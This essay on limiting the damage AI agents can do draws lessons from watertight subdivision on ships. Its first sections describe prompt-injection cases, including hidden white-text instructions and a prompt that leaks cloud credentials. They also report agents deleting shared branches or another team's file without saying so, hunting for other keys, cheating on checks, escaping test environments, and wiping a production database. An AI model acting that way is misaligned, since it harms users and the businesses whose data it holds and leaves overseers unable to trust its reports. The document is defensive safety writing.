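# Limiting the damage one AI agent can do: lessons from ship compartments and damage control

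## Why an agent's failure has to be assumed and then limited

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a shell, a browser or a database connection. A chatbot produces text for a person to act on, whereas an agent runs the command, edits the file or sends the email itself. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) describes how companies are connecting agents to customer records, ticketing systems, code repositories and financial software. Each connection adds something that the agent can break. Engineers can make failures rarer, but they can also design the system to limit the damage when one happens, as shipbuilders have done for far longer than programmers.

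An online shop might use an agent to answer support tickets. When a customer writes that a parcel arrived broken, the agent reads the ticket, looks up the order, corrects the address in the customer's record, issues a refund and replies. It does each step through a tool, which is software the agent can call, such as a database query, a refund function or an outgoing mailbox. The tools work because the agent holds credentials, meaning keys, tokens or passwords that let their holder act on a system. The database checks the key but cannot check whether the request that came with it is sensible.

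Now suppose the ticket contains an extra paragraph, in white text on a white background, with instructions to look up the last thousand customers and send their details to an outside address. If the agent complies, the attacker has carried out a prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions hidden in content it reads. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* describes nearly the same case, in which a prompt tricks a lookup agent into sending raw customer records instead of a summary. It adds that a model can also send out more private data than its user intended even without an attacker.

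An agent's blast radius is everything that its failure or takeover could damage. If the shop's key gives access only to the record of the customer who wrote the ticket, the radius is one customer, but if it gives access to the whole table, with the right to delete, the radius may be the whole business. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C advises designers to assume the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. OpenAI similarly reasons that because its browser agent, Atlas, can do much of what its user can do in a browser, a successful attack could forward email, send money or delete files.

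### Three sources of failure

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, a May 2026 account of the company's own agents, sorts risks by whether they start with a user who misuses the agent, a model that does something nobody asked for, or an outside attacker. In the shop, an employee might misuse the agent by having it refund a friend or by ordering a bulk update without understanding it, while the outside attacker is the person who writes the white text.

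Model misbehaviour needs more explanation because nobody intends it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from an internal incident log. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning side copies of a codebase, and the agent tried to delete the ones on the shared server. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, though it could have been a colleague's. A third agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other keys that might work. Some of these agents understood the goal but went too far in pursuing it, and others misjudged what they were acting on. Better models only partly solve the problem. Anthropic reports that they make fewer plain mistakes but are also better at finding ways around restrictions that nobody thought to write down.

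A failure can also have more than one source. In a February 2026 exercise at the company, a researcher emailed an employee a ready-made prompt with a friendly request to run it. Among the routine setup steps was an instruction to read the employee's cloud credentials and post them to an outside address. Claude followed that instruction in 24 of 25 runs. The attacker was outside, but the user was innocent and Claude did what the user asked, so a safeguard that compares the agent's actions with the user's wishes would have detected no conflict. Blocking the outgoing connection, or keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach, would have prevented the leak whatever the cause.

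### What the safeguards miss

Outside attackers are hard to shut out because language models have no strict boundary between instructions and data. David C explains that a model receives the shop's instructions and the customer's ticket as one stream of text, from which it predicts the next token (a word or part of one). In a conventional database, by contrast, a programmer can separate commands from data so strictly that nothing a customer types into a form will ever run as a command. Training can push a model to favour the shop's instructions, but the model still has no built-in way to separate them from the ticket, and there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection properly. OpenAI agrees, writing in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

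Models have still become much harder to fool. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported a test by the security company Gray Swan in which strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, a hundred would almost always have succeeded (1 − 0.953¹⁰⁰ is about 99%), so some of the situations evidently held up against repeated attempts. For the later Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic gives about 0.1% on a single attempt and 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts, in which the attacker adjusts to what has failed. The two tests may not be the same, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain. The figure for a single attempt is the wrong one to plan with, because anyone who can open support tickets for free can open a hundred.

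Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a newer evaluation with better results, which the company commissioned from an outside tester, Trajectory Labs. It used 72 injection scenarios, each run ten times. With Anthropic's action filter switched on, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in its own reviewed mode. But the attacks were optimised against an older Claude model and were not adapted to the newer ones. Even with no successes in 720 attempts, the true rate could be about 0.4%, or higher because ten runs of one scenario are not ten separate tests. A buyer also may not be using one of the best models. In a December 2026 comparison by Gray Swan, the chance of a hijack across 15 attacks ranged from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super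 VL, according to the Chinese financial site 东方财富网, in *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026).

That comparison comes from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that also covers deliberate misuse by users. Its testers try to talk models into helping with chemical and biological weapons. With OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, they succeeded on a single attempt 1.4% of the time for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological ones. With Google's Gemini 4 Neon, they succeeded 5.7% and 6.2% of the time. A model can at least recognise these requests as dangerous. But an employee who asks for an unearned refund sends the same words as one who asks for a fair refund, and the text alone may give the model no reason to refuse.

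The best public figures on failures that nobody asked for concern cheating, also called reward hacking, in which an agent passes the check on its work without properly doing the work, or crosses a boundary to pass it. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case from the tracker, in which an agent told to free up space in a shared store of build files deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it. Across 25 scenarios, Gray Swan found cheating in 0.8% of runs for GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. 东方财富网 also gives figures of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Twenty-five scenarios is a small sample, and the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The order among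 the best models is therefore uncertain, but they clearly cheat less than the worst.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had already looked for cheating in its hacking exercises, where the rules limit what a model may attack. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it tested tried to cheat. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives the rates over 475 runs per model, including 14.1% for GPT-5.4 and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. AISI treats its rates as lower bounds because its monitor may miss cases. It found no clear trend as models grew more capable, so there is little reason to expect that a more capable model will cheat less.

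A model's cheating rate can also depend on what it sees other agents do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. When the shared record of teammates' work was empty, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Anyone who puts several agents on one ticket queue could therefore see far more cheating than tests of a single agent would predict.

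Operators can put a check between the agent and its tools. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, has a filter, itself an AI model, that judges each risky action before it runs. In its first published test, the filter caught about 83% of overeager actions and missed about 17%. Anthropic makes clear that this result rests on 52 real cases, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The filter's fast first stage alone missed only 6.6% of overeager actions, but it also blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. Adding a slower second stage cut the false alarms to 0.4% but missed more overeager actions.

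The older safeguard is to ask a person. Claude Code's users approved about 93% of permission requests according to the May account, and 97% by August. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate proves little in itself, but Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This decline is approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each request as they answer more of them. Users reject more when the requests are rarer and cover larger decisions, and they turn down 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval.

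The filter blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had stopped only six of the 116 it let through, which gives little reason to expect that a person checking commands after the filter would catch the rest. The testers may have been careless because they were not working on their own code, and Anthropic was arguing for the filter as the default. Even so, 110 dangerous commands out of 1,053 got past both checks.

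### Likelihood and size

All the measurements so far concern how likely a failure is. Engineers can change the size of a failure independently of its likelihood.

Suppose the shop's agent closes 500 tickets a day and goes badly wrong on one in a thousand, so it fails every two days on average. A model ten times as reliable would fail every twenty days, but each failure could still expose every customer if the agent's key opens the whole customer table. The shop could instead keep the old model, limit the key to the record attached to the current ticket, and have the payment system refuse any refund above £50. The agent would fail as often as before, but each failure could expose only one customer's record or lose at most £50.

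Companies already assume that human staff will sometimes fail, and they limit the damage. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares the agent with a support worker who can hand out refunds and gift cards. Customers will lie to that worker, and some will make threats. The employer writes rules but expects someone to get around them, so other systems cap refunds and flag suspicious messages. OpenAI recommends building the same controls for an agent that a human in that job would face.

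The likelihood of failure and the damage it could do can also move in opposite directions, so a falling failure rate doesn't prove that risk is falling. Anthropic writes that training and safeguards have steadily lowered the likelihood of failure, while the potential damage grows as agents gain abilities and access. By May 2026 the company routinely gave Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services, which it would have refused to do a year earlier.

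The number of failures is also a poor measure of harm because most failures do little damage. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints from users about misbehaving agents. An AI classifier rated 40.7% of them as negligible, 38.1% as minor and 3.4%, or 121 reports, as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the reports, and people choose what to post, so the percentages are rough at best. They are consistent with the incident log, where one mistake threatens a stray branch and another threatens a production database.

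Limiting the size of failures has drawbacks. An agent that can only read records cannot correct an address. Limits can also fail. In the summer of 2026, models from several developers got out of the restricted environments in which those developers were testing them, as TechTarget recounts. A small blast radius also does not make up for an agent cheating in half its runs, because the agent will keep spoiling the one record it needs to change. Sometimes no acceptable limit exists. Anthropic held back its Claude Mythos Preview model from general release in April 2026 because it judged the blast radius too high, and David C suggests that a language model may be the wrong choice for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

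Ships are a useful comparison because their builders faced the same choice and left a long record of what they tried. Charts, lighthouses and lookouts made collisions and groundings rarer but didn't end them. Builders accepted that some hulls would be holed, so they divided them with bulkheads, upright walls that confine flooding to one compartment if they are watertight. They later began to ask how many compartments could flood before the ship sank. Navies added damage control, the organised work of a crew to confine flooding and fire, keep the ship stable and restore its functions. The record also includes failures, in which water spread through an open door or a pipe, or over the tops of the bulkheads.

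## How ships came to be divided into watertight compartments

A ship floats because it pushes aside water weighing as much as the ship. When a hole floods part of the hull, that part no longer helps to hold the ship up, so the ship settles deeper until the rest of the hull pushes aside enough extra water to make up the loss. On a ship without bulkheads, the water spreads from end to end and leaves no unflooded part of the hull to do this. Bulkheads confine the water to one compartment. If the new waterline lies below their tops, the flooding stops and the ship stays afloat.

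A hypothetical barge with ten equal, empty compartments floats 5 metres deep and has bulkheads 8 metres high. If one compartment floods, the other nine must support the barge's whole weight, and it settles to 5 × 10/9, or about 5.6 metres. With two flooded it settles to about 6.3 metres, and with three to 7.1. A fourth would take it to 8.3 metres, putting the waterline above the bulkheads, so water would pour over them into the next compartment and the barge would sink. A real ship can reach that point sooner, because water at one end pulls that end down.

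How much water a compartment can take in also depends on its contents. Its permeability is the share of its volume that water can fill, and cargo or coal lowers it. Edward Wilding, a naval architect at the Titanic's builders, Harland and Wolff, gave his assumptions to the British government's inquiry into the sinking (British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry, *Testimony of Edward Wilding*). He assumed that cargo would keep water out of about a quarter of a hold, and that water could fill half the space in a coal bunker. The bulkhead must also withstand the pressure of the water. Wilding testified that this pressure depends only on the water's depth, so a layer of water an inch thick presses on the bulkhead as hard as a whole hold filled to the same depth.

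Most bulkheads run across the ship. Builders can also add bulkheads along its length, which further reduces the space that one hole can flood, but the water then stays on one side and makes the ship list, or lean. A list can make it impossible to lower the lifeboats on the high side. Wilding therefore told the British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry that flooded side compartments could make half the lifeboats useless. The list also brings the tops of the crosswise bulkheads closer to the water on the low side. Wilding thought the ship would probably roll over if 300 to 400 feet of one side flooded amidships.

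Cunard's designer, whose Lusitania and Mauretania had lengthwise walls, disagreed. According to a newspaper report in the New Zealand archive Papers Past, he saw no difficulty in correcting a list by flooding the opposite compartment. Wilding objected that the pipes worked slowly and that coal dust would clog any valve in a bunker. The inquiry's advisers thought that lengthwise walls would have kept the Titanic afloat, with a list that the crew could have corrected. But they were judging one accident, and adding walls does not always make a ship safer, because a wall can also confine water where it does more harm.

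### From junks to the bulkhead committee

Chinese shipbuilders were fitting watertight bulkheads in junks by the Song dynasty (960–1279). In Britain the idea spread with iron steamships. Grace's Guide's *Charles Wye Williams* credits Williams, who had long ties to the City of Dublin Steam Packet Company, with the first iron bulkheads in a ship, the paddle steamer Garryowen, in 1835. Hebert's *Subdivision Of Steam Vessel Hull* reprints his argument, which started from the usual accidents, in which steamers struck rocks or each other. Bulkheads could also slow a fire. Chest of Books' *Iron Bulkheads* puts their cost at £290 for each of two ships and considers this trifling, but complains that few owners had followed the Dublin company's example.

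Lengthwise walls were not new either. At the American Limitation of Liability Hearings over the Titanic, a witness agreed that the Great Eastern, a giant steamer of the 1850s, had them, along with an inner skin. So the main techniques existed long before 1912, but it was unclear whether anyone would make owners use them.

The British government offered a reward instead. Under rules made after an Act of 1888, a ship that could float in moderate weather with any two compartments open to the sea needed only half the additional boats or rafts otherwise required. Someone had to decide which ships qualified, and in 1890 the Board of Trade, the ministry that regulated shipping, appointed a committee that included Sir Edward Harland of Harland and Wolff, according to Hansard, the record of Parliament's debates.

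The committee spent about a year on experiments and reported in 1891. Its report (British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry, *Report of Bulkheads Committee*) defined the two-compartment test precisely. With any two adjoining compartments open to the sea, the water had to stay below a "margin-of-safety line". The bulkhead deck is the deck to which all the bulkheads rise, and amidships the line was below it by 3% of the ship's depth to that deck.

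Any ship could meet the test, but a small one would then have holds too short for trade. The committee therefore proposed six grades. Passenger steamers of 425 feet or more, and cross-channel steamers of any length, would have to survive the flooding of any two adjoining compartments. Passenger steamers between 300 and 350 feet would have to survive the flooding of any two adjoining compartments among the front three, but only one compartment elsewhere. Cargo steamers between 260 and 300 feet would have to survive the flooding of any one compartment in the front half of the ship. A compartment with a lengthwise wall would still count as one compartment unless the owner could show that flooding one side would not make the ship list dangerously. To encourage compliance, the committee suggested excusing owners who met their grade from carrying any of the additional boats.

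In June 1892 the Board's president told Parliament that it was allowing ships that met the recommendations to carry fewer life-saving appliances, according to Hansard. Asked in 1895 about making the recommendations compulsory, the government answered, also in Hansard, that neither the committee nor its predecessor had proposed this and that a bill would meet "much resistance". Allowing the ships with the best bulkheads to carry fewer boats had an obvious weakness, because boats are most useful when the bulkheads have failed.

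### The Titanic

The Titanic exceeded the 1891 standard. Its builders had drawn the waterline that would result from flooding each pair of adjoining compartments. In the worst case, the waterline was 2 feet 7 inches below the tops of the bulkheads, about double the committee's margin. By the night of the accident in April 1912, the ship was floating higher because it had burned much of its coal. According to the British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry's *Description of the Damage to the Ship and its Gradual Final Effect*, it could then have survived with the four foremost compartments flooded.

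The iceberg opened six of the Titanic's compartments: the forepeak (the small space at the very front), holds 1, 2 and 3, and boiler rooms 6 and 5. In the first five, water stood about 14 feet above the keel within ten minutes and was coming in far faster than the pumps could remove it. Those five were enough to sink the ship. Boiler room 6 probably filled within an hour, and by then the bow was so low that water ran over the top of the next bulkhead into boiler room 5. As that room filled, the bow sank further and water spilled over the bulkhead behind it, and so on towards the stern.

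Boiler room 5 had its own leak, about as strong as a deck hose. According to the British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry's *Gradual Effect of the Damage*, a coal bunker held that water for about an hour, until the water burst the bunker's door, which was weaker than the wall around it.

Wilding estimated that some 16,000 tons of water came in during the first 40 minutes or so, which required openings of only about 12 square feet in all. A single slit 200 feet long would have averaged three-quarters of an inch wide, so he concluded that the ice had made a series of separate holes. He was also sure that the ship would have reached port if it had hit the iceberg head-on. The first 80 to 100 feet of the bow would have crumpled, killing the firemen in their quarters there, but the flooding would have stopped at the first two compartments. The ship sank because a light blow caused damage across too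 many watertight walls. A large hole in one place would have done less harm, so how dramatic a failure looks at the start can be a poor guide to how serious it is.

A better-divided Titanic's chance of surviving would have depended partly on whether the ice had damaged boiler room 4, the seventh compartment from the bow. Two trimmers, who moved coal to the furnaces, reported water rising there from under the floor. Wilding believed them and suspected a second light contact with the ice. The British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry called the evidence of damage there "very doubtful". Its *Effect of Additional Subdivision on Flotation* considers both possibilities, and the table combines its findings with Wilding's testimony.

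| Change to the ship | Boiler room 4 stays dry | Boiler room 4 floods too |
|---|---|---|
| None | Sinks | Sinks |
| All bulkheads raised to D deck | Sinks | Sinks |
| Bulkhead behind boiler room 5 raised to C deck, one deck higher | Floats | Sinks |
| Bulkhead deck made watertight | Floats | Sinks |
| Bulkhead deck made watertight, and bulkhead behind boiler room 4 raised to D deck | Floats | Floats |

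With boiler room 4 flooded as well (the right-hand column), Wilding told the British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry that "no possible vertical extension of the existing bulkheads" would have saved the ship. Three years later, in testimony quoted in Chirnside's *FAQ*, he said it would still have sunk if the bulkheads had reached the top of the funnels. Higher bulkheads stop water from moving aft, but they don't help the compartments already open to the sea, and the rest of the hull could not keep the ship afloat with seven of those flooded. A watertight deck acts as a lid on each flooded compartment, so the space above it stays dry and continues to hold the ship up.

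Harland and Wolff later raised the bulkhead between boiler rooms 4 and 5 on the Titanic's sister ships, Olympic and Britannic, to the underside of B deck. In theory, the ships could then float with the first six compartments flooded, though with the bow under water.

Wilding also explained why builders had not done all this before. A watertight deck needs openings for the boilers' exhaust and for ventilation, and each opening needs a watertight casing like a funnel. Cargo hatches are hard to keep watertight. If the deck is high enough above the waterline to keep the ship afloat with any two compartments flooded, much of the ship becomes useless for passengers or crew, and nobody would build it because it could not earn money. A watertight deck near the waterline might have saved the Titanic, but in other accidents water on top of it could have capsized the ship, as had happened to the battleship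 HMS Victoria. The main obstacle to raising the bulkheads to C deck was another safety rule. The Board of Trade required exits from the third-class dining rooms and the crew's quarters, and the higher bulkheads would have blocked them.

The regulator, the Board of Trade, could legally require only four watertight bulkheads in a steamship. The British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry's *Powers of the Board re Design of Vessels* judged this quite inadequate. The Board could examine a ship's subdivision further only if the owner invited it to, usually in the hope of carrying fewer boats. Owners had done so 103 times in 18 years, and the Board had declared itself satisfied in 69 of those cases, but nobody had sent it the Titanic's flooding plans.

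Wilding's firm still preferred making ships better able to stay afloat to adding lifeboats, and the commissioner, Lord Mersey, agreed that a ship certain to float would hardly need lifeboats at all. But his final advice, in the British Wreck Commissioner's Inquiry's *Recommendations*, was to provide lifeboats for everyone on board, whatever the ship's subdivision. This would end the old bargain of allowing fewer lifeboats in exchange for better subdivision. The *Recommendations* also called for power to inspect and change the designs of passenger ships early in construction, and for an international conference.

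### Fixed standards for flooding

The government appointed a new Bulkhead Committee in May 1912, before Mersey reported. The Spectator (1912) expected it to address the difficult question of combining lengthwise walls with crosswise ones. The shipbuilder Archibald Denny chaired the committee, which was to define efficient subdivision for each class of ship, according to Marine Review (1912). Mersey gave it further questions about inner skins and watertight decks. In March 1913, ministers were still waiting for the committee's report before deciding whether to seek new powers over ship plans (Hansard, 1913).

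The international conference produced a Convention on Safety of Life at Sea in 1914. Marine Review's *Safety at Sea* (1914) summarises its method, which began with a margin line 3 inches below the top of the bulkhead deck. For each point along the hull, designers worked out the floodable length, which was the longest stretch centred on that point that could flood without submerging the margin line. They had to assume standard permeabilities, the share of each space that water could fill, such as 60% for cargo spaces and 95% for passenger cabins.

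They then multiplied the floodable length by a "factor of subdivision" to get the longest compartment allowed. If the floodable length was 50 metres and the factor was 1, a compartment could be 50 metres long, and the ship could survive the flooding of one compartment. With a factor of 0.5, the limit was 25 metres, and the ship could survive the flooding of two adjoining compartments. The factor fell as ships grew longer, and it fell faster for ships that mainly carried passengers. For those, Marine Review (1914) gives values of 1.00 at 79 metres, 0.50 at 149 metres and 0.34 at 274 metres, which is close to the one-third needed to survive the flooding of three. Ships of 251 metres (823 feet) or more, which would have included the Titanic, also needed a floodable length at the bow of at least 28% of the ship's length, divided into at least four compartments.

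The 1914 convention was meant to cover ships begun after July 1915, but the First World War intervened and it never came into force, according to *History of life-saving appliances requirements* by the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping. Later rules kept its approach. A later convention text held by the National Library of New Zealand also sets a factor from the ship's length and a score for the service it performs. The modern rules quoted in IMO's *Damage Stability* repeat, almost word for word, the 1914 convention's main aim that ships should be as efficiently subdivided as their service allows.

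Naval architects call such rules deterministic. The regulator specifies the damage in advance, such as flooding of any two adjoining compartments, and the ship passes only if it survives. Such rules are easy to check, but they treat common and rare damage alike. A designer also gets no credit for a ship that could survive the flooding of three compartments where other ships are most likely to hit it.

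### The subdivision index

In 1973 IMO's assembly adopted Resolution A.265(VIII), a set of probability-based rules for passenger ships that owners could use in place of the fixed rules. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Subdivision and Damage Stability of Dry Cargo Vessels* (1993) describes how regulators built on that work to write a similar rule, effective from February 1992, for cargo ships of 100 metres or more. In 2006 IMO adopted a common probabilistic method for passenger and cargo ships built from 1 January 2009.

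IMO's *Revised Explanatory Notes to the SOLAS Chapter II-1 Subdivision and Damage Stability* (SOLAS is the convention on the safety of life at sea) give the present rule as

A = Σ pᵢsᵢ, with A ≥ R.

Each i is one possible case of damage, in which a collision opens a particular compartment or group of adjoining compartments. If a collision holes the ship, pᵢ is the probability that it causes exactly that damage, and sᵢ is the probability that the ship then neither sinks nor capsizes. The designer multiplies pᵢ by sᵢ for every case and adds up the results (Σ) to get A, the attained subdivision index. R, the required index, is the minimum the regulator accepts, which can depend on such things as the ship's size and the number of passengers.

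An invented ship has five cases of damage, with p = 0.25, 0.30, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10. These add up to 1, since one of them must happen. The ship's chances of survival are s = 1, 0.9, 1, 0.6 and 0. Then

A = (0.25 × 1) + (0.30 × 0.9) + (0.20 × 1) + (0.15 × 0.6) + (0.10 × 0)
= 0.25 + 0.27 + 0.20 + 0.09 + 0 = 0.81.

If R were 0.80, the ship would pass.

A real calculation has many more cases, and the designer repeats it for three loading conditions. The result at the deepest draught (the ship's depth in the water) counts for 40%, the result for a partly loaded ship for another 40%, and the result for a lightly loaded ship for 20%. If the final waterline would reach an opening that lets water spread further, the designer has to calculate s both with and without that extra flooding and keep the lower value.

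The values of p come from records of past collisions. For the cargo-ship rule, IMO had 811 damage reports, of which 296 covered rammed ships and gave the ship's size and the location, length and depth of the hole. Damage tended to grow in proportion to the ship's length. But too few cases involved ships over 200 metres to draw conclusions about them, so the rule-makers relied on an assumption. IMO therefore presents A as a way to compare ships, not as an exact probability of survival. A also assumes that a collision has happened, so it leaves out how often collisions occur. Separate rules deal with grounding and with damage to the bow.

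The Coast Guard liked the freedom this gave designers, who could put fewer walls in one part of a ship if they added more where damage was more likely. But the same freedom lets the invented ship pass with 0.81 even though the fifth case, one collision in ten, always sinks it. If the regulator raised R to 0.90, the designer could meet it by making the second and fourth cases fully survivable, without improving the fifth. Those changes would add 0.03 and 0.06, bringing A to exactly 0.90. Anyone who applies the same sum to an agent's failures could likewise see the average improve while its worst component stays at zero.

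Regulators saw the problem and added a fixed requirement for passenger ships, which must survive a set "minor damage" whatever their index. According to IMO's notes, the index would ideally need no fixed requirements beside it, but this one was added to prevent designs with what people might see as unacceptably vulnerable spots along the hull. A passenger ship can still pass with a case like the fifth, provided that only a hole bigger than the minor damage would cause it.

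## Estimating how much one failure can damage

A naval architect can test a design on paper by supposing that each compartment floods in turn and working out whether the ship would still float. An operator can test a deployment similarly by supposing that one agent has failed and working out what it could damage. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that this potential damage, or blast radius, depends on what the agent is able to do, regardless of its instructions. If the agent's key can delete a database, adding a warning to the prompt not to delete anything doesn't change the blast radius.

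### Listing what an agent can reach

The estimate starts with a list of every tool and credential the agent holds. tianpan.co's *Agent Blast Radius* (2026), a practitioner's guide, recommends working out the worst each tool could do with the wrong inputs, whether anyone could undo it, and whether the agent needs the tool at all. The answers should cover everything the tool can do, including things its designers didn't intend. For example, a document search that accepts wildcards (symbols that match anything) might return the whole archive, and a calendar tool might also be able to delete events.

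The operator then has to trace what each item gives access to, because one credential can lead to others. *Heat-ray* (Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, 2009) showed how this happens in an ordinary office network. When someone logs in to a computer, the computer stores a ticket that lets it act for that person elsewhere. An attacker who controls the computer can use the ticket to take over every machine on which that person has administrator's rights, collect the tickets stored there, and repeat the process. *Heat-ray* represents the network as a graph in which an arrow from A to B means that whoever controls A also controls B. A machine's blast radius is everything an attacker can reach from it by following the arrows.

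They applied this to one organisation with 197,631 machines, using about a week of login records from 2007. Of 1,000 randomly chosen machines, 981 could each lead to more than 1,000 others. The software then proposed permissions and logins to remove, and the researchers accepted the changes they thought would not stop anyone from working. After ten rounds and 1,745 accepted changes, only 41 machines in a fresh sample of 1,000 could lead that far. Simple rules that took administrator's rights from the groups that looked most dangerous, and restricted where powerful accounts could log in, still left more than 240 such machines. These rules treated each permission separately, while the software calculated how removing it would change the whole graph.

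The researchers calculated these results from the graph without carrying out any attacks, and they studied only one organisation. But according to *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (2026), tools such as BloodHound have made this kind of analysis standard practice in company security. It also suits agents, because an agent with access to a server's files may find keys in them.

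### Permissions that are dangerous together

Each arrow starts from a single item, so the arrows don't show damage that requires a combination of permissions. The online shop's agent can read the customer table and send email. Reading the table is harmless if the agent can't send the records anywhere, and sending email reveals little if it has no records to send, but with both permissions it can leak every customer's details. *ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls this permission laundering, where an agent reads a confidential document, summarises it and sends the summary out, passing the permission check at every step.

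The list of reachable actions therefore has to be closed under combination, meaning that no combination of items on it makes possible anything that is not already there. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, gives a simple procedure. The operator writes down rules of the form "whoever can do all of these things can also do that". If C₀ is the set of permissions the agent starts with, then

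Cᵢ₊₁ = Cᵢ plus the result of every rule whose conditions are all in Cᵢ,

and the operator repeats the step until it adds nothing new.

Suppose the shop's agent can correct addresses, issue refunds, read the customer table, send email and read the files on its own server, one of which contains a cloud key. The first pass adds obtaining the key and leaking customer details, which requires both the table and email. The second adds deleting the database and deleting the backups, both of which the key allows. The third adds losing the data for good, which requires both deletions, and a fourth pass adds nothing.

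The same reasoning applies to several agents. If one agent can only read the table and another can only send email, each is safe alone, but the pair can leak the records if the first can pass them to the second. Spera proves that checking agents one at a time can never rule this out, and notes that security researchers have studied such combinations of privileges for decades. Of 900 recorded tasks from public benchmarks, 42.6% included a step that needed several capabilities at once. Combinations are therefore common, but these were ordinary tasks, so the figure doesn't measure how many combinations are dangerous.

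The procedure can only find what the rules describe. Jiang and colleagues built a system that blocks dangerous chains of tools using written descriptions of what each tool may do with data. It blocked 100% of attacks when experts wrote the descriptions and 27.3% when the descriptions were naive. An estimate of the blast radius depends on the same kind of description, so it could miss a great deal if the description is careless.

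### Loss, speed and reversibility

Once the list is complete, the operator can rate each action on it. The figures below are invented, for a shop with 20,000 customers.

| Reachable action | Worst loss | Time needed | Can the shop undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change customers' addresses | 20,000 wrong addresses | Minutes | Yes, from a backup |
| Issue refunds | £72,000 an hour | Hours | Partly |
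| Email customer records to an outsider | 20,000 customers' details | Seconds | No |
| Delete the database and its backups | All the shop's records | Seconds | No |

The "yes" in the first row is doubtful, because the last row puts the backups within the agent's reach.

The damage also depends on how long the agent keeps going. Kovrr's *What to require before trusting an agent risk figure* argues that detection time belongs in the calculation for this reason. If the agent can issue a £40 refund every two seconds, the shop loses £72,000 if someone notices after an hour, but £6,000 if someone notices after five minutes. Faster detection does not help with the last row. In April 2026 a programming agent took nine seconds to delete the production database and all the backups of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS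 Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The outage lasted 30 hours, and the company permanently lost some recent data. It had to rely partly on a three-month-old copy kept elsewhere, according to Halamish and Tokarev's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (2026).

### Worst case and expected loss

A table of worst losses doesn't show how likely they are. The expected loss, which is the average loss over many years, includes likelihood but can hide the benefit of division.

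Suppose an agent holds ten customers' records under one identity, meaning one account with its own credentials. The identity has a 0.05 probability of failing in a given year, and a failure exposes all ten customers' records. The expected loss is 0.05 × 10, or 0.5 customers' records a year. If the operator instead gives each customer's records a separate identity with the same probability of failing, the expected loss is 10 × 0.05 × 1, which is still 0.5 customers' records a year.

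The chance of losing all ten records in a year is 5% with one identity, but 0.05¹⁰, or about 10⁻¹³, with ten identities that fail independently. However, the chance of losing at least one record rises from 5% to 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Most operators should still prefer ten identities, because a business that can cope with one angry customer may not survive ten at once. Budgeting by the average loss alone would miss this benefit, because the average is the same in both arrangements.

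The example is pessimistic if failures come from mistakes in the agent's work, because an identity that handles a tenth of the work should fail about a tenth as often, which would lower the expected loss to about 0.05 records. The fixed failure probability of 0.05 fits an attacker better, since the attacker can attack each identity as hard as before.

### Failures with a common cause

The figure of 10⁻¹³, or one total loss in ten trillion years, is implausibly low. It holds only if nothing can defeat all ten identities together. A stolen master key could, and so could a hidden instruction that works on every copy of the model.

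Nuclear engineers ran into the same problem with backup equipment. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, trace the first guideline on modelling these failures to a 1975 reactor safety study. The simplest method is the beta-factor model, in which a fraction β of each component's failures has a common cause and the rest are independent. When the common cause occurs, every component in the group fails.

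If β is 0.1 and p, the yearly probability that one identity fails, is 0.05, the yearly chance of a common-cause failure is βp = 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, or 0.5%. The chance that all ten identities fail is about the same, because the chance that they all fail independently is negligible. It would still be about 0.5% if a larger customer base were split among a thousand identities. Splitting customers among identities can therefore reduce the chance of total loss from p to about βp, but not below that.

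| Arrangement | Expected records lost per year | Chance of losing any | Chance of losing all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| One identity | 0.5 | 5% | 5% |
| Ten identities, β = 0 | 0.5 | 40% | about 10⁻¹³ |
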